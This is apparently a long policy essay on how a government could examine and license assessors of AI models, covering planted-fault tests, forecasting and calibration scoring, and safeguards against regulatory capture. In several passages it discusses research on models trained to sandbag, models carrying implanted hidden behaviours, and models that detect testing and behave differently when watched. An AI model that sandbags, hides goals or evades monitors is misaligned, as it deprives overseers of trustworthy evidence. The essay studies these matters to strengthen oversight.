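Ten guesses is too many for a licensing test, because an assessor that made nine false accusations for each real finding would be useless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) has stricter rules. One team prepares models, some of which sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test), and another team has to identify which ones do. To win clearly, the second team must put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for every model that sandbags and at 50% or less for every model that doesn't. A referee must also find the team's evidence clear enough to follow.

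A perfect score is stronger evidence of competence when more faults were planted. If a body detects each fault independently with probability *p*, it finds all *n* faults with probability *pⁿ*. A body that detects 90% of faults would find 29 out of 29 with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%. A perfect score on 29 faults therefore shows a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. Showing a rate of at least 99% with the same confidence takes 299 faults, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just below 5%.

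This test also rejects many good candidates. A body that detects 98% of faults has only a 56% chance of finding all 29. The examiner can make the test fairer by allowing one or two misses, but then has to plant more faults to still reject weak candidates.

| Planted faults | Misses allowed | Chance that a body detecting 90% passes | Chance that a body detecting 98% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 4.7% | 56% |
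| 46 | 1 | 4.8% | 77% |
| 61 | 2 | 4.9% | 88% |

Letting candidates who fail the 29-fault test retake it with new faults would also help the good body, but it would nearly double the weak body's chance of passing, to about 9%.

The examiner also needs clean models, because otherwise a body that reported a fault in every model would get a perfect score. If the candidate raises no false alarms on 29 clean models, its false-alarm rate is below 10%, again with 95% confidence. At two working days per model, 29 faulty and 29 clean models would take a team 116 working days. Testing 299 faulty models would take nearly 600, even without clean ones. The examiner also has to confirm that each planted fault appears. Sheshadri and colleagues checked every model in 50 scenarios.

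Candidates may work harder when they know they are being examined. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding test cases in evaluators' ordinary work where possible, as some forensic laboratories do. For AI, a developer would have to present the test model as one of its own and make sure nobody released it.

### Why unknown faults escape the calculation

The 95% confidence applies only to faults like the planted ones. In the AuditBench experiments, the investigator's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. They trained two groups of models to have the same 14 behaviours, using documents describing the behaviours for one group and example conversations for the other. With its best tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in over 80% of attempts on the first group, but the tool helped much less with the second.

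Planting many similar faults also makes a test look stronger than it is. Suppose 29 faults belong to 14 kinds, and the candidate finds either every fault of a given kind or none of them. A perfect score then amounts to only 14 independent successes, which show a detection rate of at least 81%, rather than the 90% that 29 independent successes would show.

Faults that no examiner has imagined are a more serious problem. Suppose a body finds 98% of familiar faults but only 20% of unfamiliar ones, and that 30% of the serious faults in real models are unfamiliar. It would probably do well in the examination but would find only about 75% of serious faults overall. Nobody can measure in advance what share of serious faults will be unfamiliar. For example, few examiners would have thought to plant a large group of agents that coordinated an attack through a message board before OpenAI's agents did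 so in July.

Examiners can narrow the gap by hiring people from outside the usual group of AI evaluators to invent faults, and by turning each real incident into a new test. Even so, a high score is better evidence that a body will catch known kinds of fault than new ones.

### A limited trial

A body that passes the examination could spend its first year evaluating real models alongside an established assessor and giving the agency non-binding advice. This would test things the examination cannot, such as whether the team finishes on time, keeps secrets, and gets answers from a reluctant company. If the body does well, the agency could give it binding authority over one kind of risk at a time.

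Brundage and colleagues suggest checking the quality of audits by having a second auditor repeat the work with the same access, and by measuring how often auditors given the same evidence agree. A high agreement rate can mislead when most models pass. If two assessors each pass 95% of models at random, they will agree about 90.5% of the time. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In this example, assessors who agreed on 92% of models would score only about 0.16. Assessors with a high kappa may still both miss the same faults.

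A trial can also make the candidate look more competent than it is. The candidate may assign its best people, and developers may be unusually helpful to a newcomer they hope will be lenient. The agency could limit these effects by requiring the same staff to continue after the trial and by including one or two planted cases.

### Models that recognise a test and tests that grow old

An assessor who is good at finding faults in a model that behaves normally may still be fooled by one that detects it is being tested, and Transluce's findings make this a practical concern. Chiodo, the Cambridge auditor, told Krywko that evaluators need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of ordinary use do not let evaluators anticipate problems. Evaluators probably need both tests and records of real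 use, because the records can show whether test results hold outside the test, but only tests can explore situations that have not yet occurred.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings that evaluators tried. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as they move from single models to groups of interacting agents, because more things can vary. An examiner could therefore give candidate institutions a model that behaves well in the test they are likely to run and badly in a realistic simulation of its use. A competent candidate might miss the fault, but it would say how little its test had covered instead of declaring the model safe, as a weak one would.

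Tests also go out of date. On some very hard tests, recent models have gone from getting nearly everything wrong to getting nearly everything right in about a year or less. Once every new model gets close to full marks, the test can no longer show which is most capable or how far any of them has passed a danger threshold. Proficiency tests for assessors can also lose their value, because candidates may have practised on the test cases. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, published their models for other researchers to use, so candidates for a licence could practise on them. An examiner therefore needs the money to keep making new, secret cases.

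### Checking the AI tools

Assessors increasingly need AI to read more material than people can, as METR's team did to review OpenAI's transcripts. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that produced useful evidence by themselves did not help an AI investigator, because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. One tool, meant to make the models under investigation more honest, reduced the investigator's success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. An examiner should therefore test the candidate's people and tools together, and test them again when the candidate adopts a new tool.

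Human checks can be weaker than they look. In the joint exercise on AI agents, the institutes measured how often AI judges disagreed with human annotators (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). But the annotators could see the AI judges' verdicts, which may have influenced their own and made the AI judges look more accurate.

A better check is for people to read a random sample of transcripts without seeing the tool's verdicts. If they read 299 that the tool had cleared and find no misconduct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the cleared transcripts contain any. A million cleared transcripts could still include almost 10,000 with misconduct. The calculation also assumes that the readers would recognise misconduct when they saw it, which becomes less likely as models get better at work the readers do not understand.

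### Overseers less able than those they oversee

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government implicitly assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental ability. Some theories require citizens to be able to follow the reasons for a decision, while others require them to be able to contest it, or at least to judge the authority's record. Citizens can do none of these things if they cannot understand or evaluate what the authority does.

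He distinguishes bounded from radical differences in ability. Central bankers know more about monetary policy than legislators do, but the difference is bounded. Legislators can compare inflation with the target, question the bank's leaders with help from staff economists, and replace those leaders. These checks are partly independent, so if the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still judge it by its results. The difference becomes radical when overseers can no longer evaluate performance for themselves. Publishing reasons, questioning officials and punishing failure then all stop working at once, because each depends on overseers being able to evaluate performance.

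Rost mainly discusses a hypothetical superintelligent system that holds public authority, but he thinks the same failure can occur wherever an AI system's abilities outgrow its overseers' tools for understanding it. He also considers the objection that his conclusion is built into his criteria, which come from democratic theories that value understanding and contestation. He replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same criteria. This shows that the criteria can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because he defines the superintelligent system as one whose abilities far exceed any person's.

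Existing institutions show that overseers can supervise experts much more skilled than themselves if they have an independent way to check the experts' work. An engineer at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can compare a reactor model's predictions with experimental results without being able to write the model. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can make a financial firm pay for a review by an independent expert, so its own staff do not need every skill.

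Rost discusses *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts whether offenders will commit new crimes, although the company kept its method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limitations. Researchers later found that it predicted no better than untrained people who had very little information. They could test it without knowing the method by comparing its predictions with what the offenders went on to do. The program itself was simple, so the judges' problem was secrecy and a lack of testing.

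These examples suggest that Rost is right about the importance of independent evaluation, but that a large difference in skill does not by itself prevent it. Overseers have more difficulty when all their information comes from the experts they supervise, or when results appear too rarely to judge the experts' work. AI assessors may face both problems well before any system is superintelligent.

Some claims about AI will remain easy to check. If an assessor says a model can break into a secure network, officials can put a file on a test network and see whether the model retrieves it. They have no comparable check for the claim that a model has no hidden goals. Rost suggests confining any authority held by AI to matters where people can judge the outcomes, and a legislature could limit the binding powers of a human institution in the same way. It would have to review that limit as models improved.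 The institution's staff would probably be the first to notice that they could no longer follow what a model was doing, so the statute should require them to report it.

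## Testing a candidate's judgement under uncertainty

Two teams of assessors can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about whether to halt its release. Suppose both find that a model raises amateurs' success rate at a difficult laboratory task from 10% to 25%. One team thinks that almost anyone trying to start an epidemic would fail at a later step, and puts the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year at 0.5%. The other team puts it at 2%. A planted-fault test cannot show which team to trust, because neither has overlooked anything in the model and their disagreement is about what people will do with it.

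### When a halt is worth its cost

Suppose that a halt would cost $200 million in delay, that a catastrophe would do $50 billion of harm, and that the halt would prevent only half the expected harm because a rival could release a similar model. If *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without a halt, the halt prevents an expected *p* × $25 billion of harm, which exceeds its cost when *p* is above 0.8%. The team that says 2% should therefore recommend a halt, and the team that says 0.5% should not. If the harm were $10 billion, the threshold would be 4%, and neither team should recommend a halt.

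In general, the threshold is *C*/(*s* × *H*), where *C* is the cost of delay, *H* is the harm, and *s* is the share of the expected harm that a halt prevents.

| Input | What experts can estimate | What the principal must set |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay, *C* | Lost sales and postponed benefits | Whose losses count |
| Harm, *H* | Likely deaths, injuries and damage | The value of a life, and any extra weight for mass death |
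| Share prevented, *s* | How soon a rival or a thief could supply a similar model | Which estimate to use if experts disagree |
| Probability, *p* | The chance of a catastrophe without a halt | Which estimate to use if experts disagree |

The share of harm that a halt would prevent is easy to neglect. If rivals will release equally capable models within weeks, a halt might prevent only a tenth of the harm, which would raise the threshold in the $50 billion case from 0.8% to 4%.

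An examiner should give every candidate the same figures for how bad harm and delay would be. Otherwise, a candidate who merely values life more highly may seem to be predicting more danger.

### The Brier score

An examiner can score a candidate's probabilities once the outcomes are known. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a candidate gives three events chances of 80%, 30% and 10%, and only the first happens. Her score is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01)/3, or about 0.047. A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters, people selected for outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.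 The best AI model in that comparison scored 0.101.

A candidate gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes. If she believes an event has a 20% chance and reports a probability of *q*, her expected score is 0.2(1 − *q*)² + 0.8*q*². Lower scores are better, and this one is lowest when she reports 20%. If she says 0% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens from 0.16 to 0.20.

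The Brier score is much less useful for rare events, which matter most in a decision to halt. If no catastrophe happens, a team that gave it a 2% chance scores 0.0004 and a team that gave it a 0.5% chance scores 0.000025, a difference too small to show which team has better judgement. To show with 95% confidence that 2% was too high, an examiner would need 149 independent events that the team had given a 2% chance, none of which happened. Examiners therefore have to test candidates on more common events and hope that skill in forecasting those carries over to rare ones.

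Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, raise another objection to adding up such scores. Someone who gives a 50% chance of heads on every toss of an unfamiliar coin gets the same total whether it lands heads 50 times in 100 or all 100 times, so the total does not show whether the forecasts matched the frequency of heads.

### Cooke's classical model

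Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a different way of scoring experts, which he calls the classical model. It works as follows:

1. An analyst writes questions from the experts' field whose answers the experts do not know, but which the analyst knows or will soon learn. Ten is a common number.
2. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.
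3. The analyst scores the expert's calibration by calculating how likely such a poor match with the answers would be if the ranges were right. About nine answers in ten should fall between the low and high values. If seven out of ten fell outside, the chance would be about 1 in 110,000.
4. The analyst scores informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert who says that a city has between ten and a billion inhabitants will be right, but nobody can use the answer.
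5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.
6. The experts answer the questions that nobody can yet settle, and the analyst combines their answers using the weights.

For AI, a question in the first step might ask how many of 500 attempts to break a safeguard succeeded in an unpublished test.

Researchers can rarely check experts' answers to the questions they ultimately care about, so they use some of the questions with known answers to set the weights and the rest to test them. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. In 26 of them, weighting the experts by performance gave a better combined score than weighting them equally. If the methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur about one time in 1,000. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and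 weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 questions, and performance weighting did better in 42 of the studies.

Performance weighting won because it produced narrower ranges. The weighted panels were slightly worse calibrated on the test questions, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Cooke and colleagues consider this a modest loss, since a perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5. A regulator should be more careful, because a range that is too narrow could leave out a disaster the regulator needed to know about.

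Most of the improvement in single-number predictions came from asking for ranges at all. The average of the experts' middle values typically had an error 1.65 times that of the weighted combination of their ranges, and 1.46 times that of the equally weighted combination. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The experts' middle values averaged 533, while both combinations of their ranges came close to the correct answer of 200.

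Other researchers have been less impressed by the weights. Robert Clemen examined 14 older studies and found that weighting did better in nine, which could easily be luck. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they expanded the set to 40. They left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights, and tested them on the missing question. Colson and Cooke reply that this method favours the experts who got the missing question wrong. Suppose a coin has landed equally often on each side, and one expert gives heads an 80% chance while another gives it 20%. The experts have equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the other's weight, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance.

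That reply is convincing about the bias, but Cooke is defending his own method, and weighting did worse in four of the 33 studies no matter how many questions the analysts used to set the weights. Hanea and Nane also call the method "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

For choosing a regulator, the findings about individual experts may matter more than those about weights. *Expert elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) reports that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were well calibrated. The differences between experts were also too large to be chance. When Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel, differences that large almost never appeared. Some experts are consistently better at judging uncertainty, so a principal can look for them before appointing anyone.

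### How well experts forecast

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) recounts how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. Tetlock then collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades, and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). On average, the specialists did little better than random guessing, and worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. In their own fields, they were hardly more accurate than well-read outsiders. Those who combined many ideas and doubted themselves did better than those who explained everything with one big theory.

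Tetlock later found people who forecast much better. His team won a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency after picking a small group of superforecasters from more than 3,000 volunteers, based on their records rather than their credentials. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

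Knowledge of AI helps somewhat in forecasting its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. On average, superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI went on to make on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6%. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a rule that predicted no change. Accuracy on these questions also did not correlate with forecasters' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A principal therefore cannot assume that the best short-term forecasters are right about the largest dangers.

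In late 2025, the institute asked another panel of AI experts how well the best model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The experts had some reason to forecast low scores, because the best model had solved none of the hard problems when researchers introduced the test in *LiveCodeBench Pro*.

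This comparison is weaker than it looks. According to a reader's comment under the institute's post, the set contained only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two. A model that could solve 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 by luck about one time in 20, and testing several models raises the chance that at least one would. The problems also change every quarter, and one programming test is weak evidence of how well the same experts would judge a biological danger.

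Forecasters have sometimes predicted test scores well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed a survey of 421 people, most of them early in AI-related careers. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. But they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear danger to "high" in 2025, which it did. That one event does not prove that 30% was wrong, but many had explained that they did not expect models to give non-experts meaningful help. Predicting a danger rating is closer to a regulator's work than predicting a mathematics score.

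A candidate body's forecasts can now also be compared with those of AI systems. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several systems could no longer be told apart from that of superforecasters on its test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, which the institute acknowledges as a limitation. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of the ten best AI systems in a contest last summer, but the margin was well within what chance could produce. If a candidate body forecasts worse than AI systems anyone can use, it needs to show what else its judgement adds.

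The examination might also test skill at conditional questions, such as whether a comparable model will be on sale in three months if the government halts this one. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when an institute tested them about a year earlier. But these questions are also harder to use in an examination, because the examiner can score only the forecast for the option the government chooses. If the government halts the model, nobody learns what would have happened after a release.

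### Selection exercises

An examiner can give candidates the evidence that officials had in a past case, disguise the case, and ask for a probability and a decision. Business schools have long used one such exercise, *Carter Racing*. Students decide whether a team should race on a cold day after several engine failures, using data that engineers had before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. The failures alone show no clear link with temperature, but students who ask for data on the races without failures can see one. In the shuttle data, all four launches below 65°F had damaged seals, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones. A candidate for an AI regulator should notice when the evidence includes only failures or only successes.

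The cases need different endings. If every case ended in disaster, a candidate who always halts would get full marks. Examiners should mark the candidate's probability estimate and reasoning, not the outcome. A model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster will usually cause none, but releasing it may still be a mistake. Candidates will also recognise famous AI incidents, and examiners cannot wipe a person's memory and ask an old question again, as developers of AI forecasters can with their systems. Examiners will therefore need obscure incidents, unpublished tests or cases from other industries.

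Candidates should write down their reasons before they discuss a case. They should state the probability of harm, the share of that harm a halt would prevent, and the evidence that would change their minds. If two candidates disagree, the examiner can then see which estimate they disagree on. The examiner should mark the forecasts separately from the memo, because good writing is not evidence of accuracy. The body's members should also forecast together, as they would at work. In the 2022 study, the median forecast of a group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's.

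Another exercise asks candidates to set a decision rule before they see the evidence. A candidate might decide to halt a release if testers extract a working weapons protocol more than twice in 200 attempts, to order two more weeks of tests if they succeed once or twice, and to allow the release if they never succeed. The examiner then tells her that testers succeeded four times, and gives her a letter from the developer warning that a delay will ruin the company. She may change her decision, but only if she names a fact she did not have when she made the rule.

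If the examiner can wait six months, candidates can also forecast real events, such as whether outsiders will break a new model's safeguards within 60 days of release. No public betting market should cover these questions, because a candidate could copy its prices as easily as a language model can. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that when researchers gave GPT-4.5 market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them.

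### Why a regulator may be too cautious or too lax

A candidate who makes a wrong decision in an exercise loses little, but a regulator can lose her career, and she may be blamed more for some mistakes than for others. Researchers have studied this problem closely in drug regulation. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, reporters and members of Congress can name the victims, but if it delays a drug that would have saved people, their families may never know that it could have helped. Officials therefore have a reason to be too cautious. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that stricter American rules introduced in 1962 had harmed patients more by blocking and delaying useful drugs than they had helped them by keeping out ineffective ones.

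Officials can also be too lax when the people waiting for a decision can make themselves heard. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter found in 2002 that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease they treated had a wealthy patient organisation or more press coverage. In 2008 he and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a legal deadline were more likely to develop safety problems later, although the FDA disputed some of their data.

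An agency that applies a single standard to every drug can be too strict for one disease and too loose for another. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of approving an ineffective drug would do the least harm overall. The usual limit is 2.5%. They put the best limit at about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and at less than 2% for prostate cancer. These figures depend on how they weighed the harms.

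An AI regulator may face more pressure to be lax than a drug regulator does. A halt hurts a large company that knows what it has lost and can complain to ministers the same day, while the people it protects do not know that it has protected them. After a catastrophe, the pressure would probably reverse, and officials might halt models that carried very little risk.

In the example at the start, the $50 billion harm is 250 times the cost of delay. An official who thinks only of her career will use the public's threshold of 0.8% only if causing a catastrophe would be 250 times as bad for her as ordering a needless halt. If it would be 1,000 times as bad, she will halt a release once the probability passes 0.2%. If it would be only 20 times as bad, perhaps because she expects to have left the job by then, she will wait until it passes 10%.

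A principal can look for this bias by asking an official for her probability estimate and her decision separately. If she puts the chance of a catastrophe at 3% and still releases the model when the threshold for withholding it is 0.8%, better forecasting will not correct her decisions.

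## Keeping the body independent of those it assesses

An official can be too lax simply because she is thinking about her own career. Companies can make this worse by offering money, jobs and information to the people who assess them. Rules on independence limit what companies can offer, but in AI those rules also have to leave enough qualified people to carry out the assessments.

### Stigler's theory and a stricter test

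The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) set out the best-known theory of capture. Stigler argued that an industry often wants regulation, because a government can pay it subsidies, fix its prices and keep out competitors. Many economists had assumed instead that governments regulate industries to protect the public. A few companies each gain a lot from such rules and will spend heavily to get them, while millions of customers share the cost and each loses too little to make fighting back worthwhile. A common example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) notes that the board never approved a new major carrier in 40 years.

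Stigler's theory predicts that companies will try to influence their regulators, but it doesn't show that they succeeded in a particular case. A regulator may make a decision that pleases a company because the decision is right. Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who studied drug approvals, and the historian David Moss therefore proposed a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone who alleges capture should:

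1. give a defensible account of what the public interest requires;
2. show that decisions moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted;
3. show that the industry intended this, and that its actions plausibly caused it.

They also distinguish between strong and weak capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off without the regulation. Under weak capture, the regulation still helps the public, but less than it should, so the regulator is worth repairing.

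Suppose a verifier passes a model, and three months later the developer hires the verifier's lead partner. The hire doesn't meet the test for capture by itself, though it looks bad. An accuser would also have to show that a sound assessment would have failed the model, and that the developer used the job to get the result it wanted. A government should require that much evidence before it punishes a verifier for capture. It needs far less to ban job offers during an assessment, because the ban does little harm and doesn't accuse anyone.

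### How influence reaches an assessor

Developers can influence an assessor most directly through money. An assessor that depends on a developer's fees, or hopes for another contract, can lose income by being strict. Free use of a developer's models can have a similar effect. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out operational dependence on the company, as well as shareholdings and funding. But any evaluator that works on Anthropic's computers depends on the company to some extent.

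The prospect of a job at a company can influence an assessor who has never taken its money. If she earns $250,000 a year, and thinks a friendly report would raise her chance of a $1 million job by ten percentage points, writing one is worth an expected $75,000 a year to her. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, known as AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. He adds that no such rule can deal with an evaluator's hope that the company will invite it back.

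A developer can also influence an assessor by controlling information. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report, records that OpenAI disputed his account and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, employees who fear talking to assessors will tell them less. Academics also depend on companies, in their case for computing power. According to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and the partnerships researchers rely on for access affect the questions they ask.

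The last channel is a shared outlook. People who trained together, worked for the same employers and have the same friends tend to find the same risks acceptable. James Kwak, in Carpenter and Moss's book, calls this cultural capture and argues that it helped to make financial regulators lenient before 2008. Cultural capture is hard to prove because nobody has to offer officials anything. The industry may not even intend it, in which case the third part of Carpenter and Moss's test would not be met even though the decisions were distorted. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* describes a study of EU AI policy, which argues that large technology companies have an increasingly important role in implementing the rules that govern them. Officials who write rules alongside companies may come to see the problem as the companies do.

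### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence on how to reduce this influence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year and reported their measurements to the regulator. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants chose their auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors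 probably reported readings they had never taken.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were subject to these audits. The researchers randomly chose about half, 233 plants, for a new system:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
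3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The researchers also had the colleges back-check a sample of the plants that stayed under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported only 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors had put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of the back-checks fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

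The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from choosing more honest firms.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants, mainly because the dirtiest plants had reduced their water pollution. This effect's size is less certain than that of the effect on reporting, because it depends partly on a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference fell to 0.11 standard deviations.

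The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, probably because of how the regulator penalized plants. It threatened to close a plant, or cut off its electricity, in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was just over. Accurate reports therefore gave only the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up.

### What the experiment leaves open

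Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy payments began, which suggests those payments helped, but the researchers did not randomise that part. They also think the changes depend on one another. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency despite the checks. A randomly assigned auditor who was paid too little would still have a reason to skip measurements. A legislature that copied only the random assignment could not count on an 80% reduction in false reports.

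Some parts of the reform would suit AI well. Pollution can change between an audit and a back-check, but a developer can save an exact copy of a model so that a second team can run the same test on it a month later. Back-checks would be much less useful for judgements about whether safeguards are adequate, because two honest assessors may disagree. If a regulator paid assessors to match the back-checkers on such questions, the assessors would have a reason to guess the back-checkers' opinions instead of giving their own.

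The small number of AI developers is another difference. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and, in the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms. An AI assessor might write only four reports a year. If each had a 20% chance of a back-check, the assessor would have a 41% chance of going unchecked all year. A regulator should therefore repeat some tests from every report. It would also need to assign assessors for several years at a time, since they may spend months learning how a company works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complex fields such as financial auditing for the same reason.

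The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant, but where nobody can act on an assessor's findings, more honest reports might not make a developer more careful.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies show what can happen when a government relies on assessors but lets their clients choose and pay them. Before 2008, banks combined thousands of mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. Scholl, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an analyst refused to give the top rating, the bank would go to a more compliant agency. The agencies had government approval, but they would have lost business immediately by being strict, while any penalty for leniency was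 years away. The commission that Congress set up to investigate the financial crisis reported in 2011 that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that connect such errors to the agencies' interest in winning business. John Griffin and Dragon Tang found that one agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to its business side. Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with an agency paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more for companies that could bring more business to the company-paid agency.

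Besides having conflicts of interest, the agencies used models that underestimated the chance of house prices falling across the whole country at once. They might have made that mistake whoever paid them. An AI assessor with no financial ties to those it assesses could likewise use a test that misses the real danger.

Congress came close to changing who chose the agencies. In 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a board that would assign an agency to each new security of this kind. The final law ordered the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never created the board. The industry was well established by then. A legislature would probably find it easier to design an assignment system for AI assessors before a market develops in which developers choose their own.

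### Who should choose and pay the assessor

Who chooses an assessor and who pays it are separate decisions. For example, a developer could pay an assessor that someone else chose, or choose one paid from a common fund.

| Arrangement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses and pays | Audits under Illinois law | Quick to arrange, and a good match of skills | Strict assessors may lose clients |
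| Developer pays, but a third party assigns | Audits of most English local councils | Developer cannot shop for leniency | Developer may still press for a cheap, short assessment unless the third party sets the fee |
| Pooled levy pays | Proposed funds for AI assessment | No single developer controls an assessor's income | Developers together may press for a small budget |
| Government pays | The UK's AI Security Institute | No company money | Politicians can cut the budget, and pay is lower |

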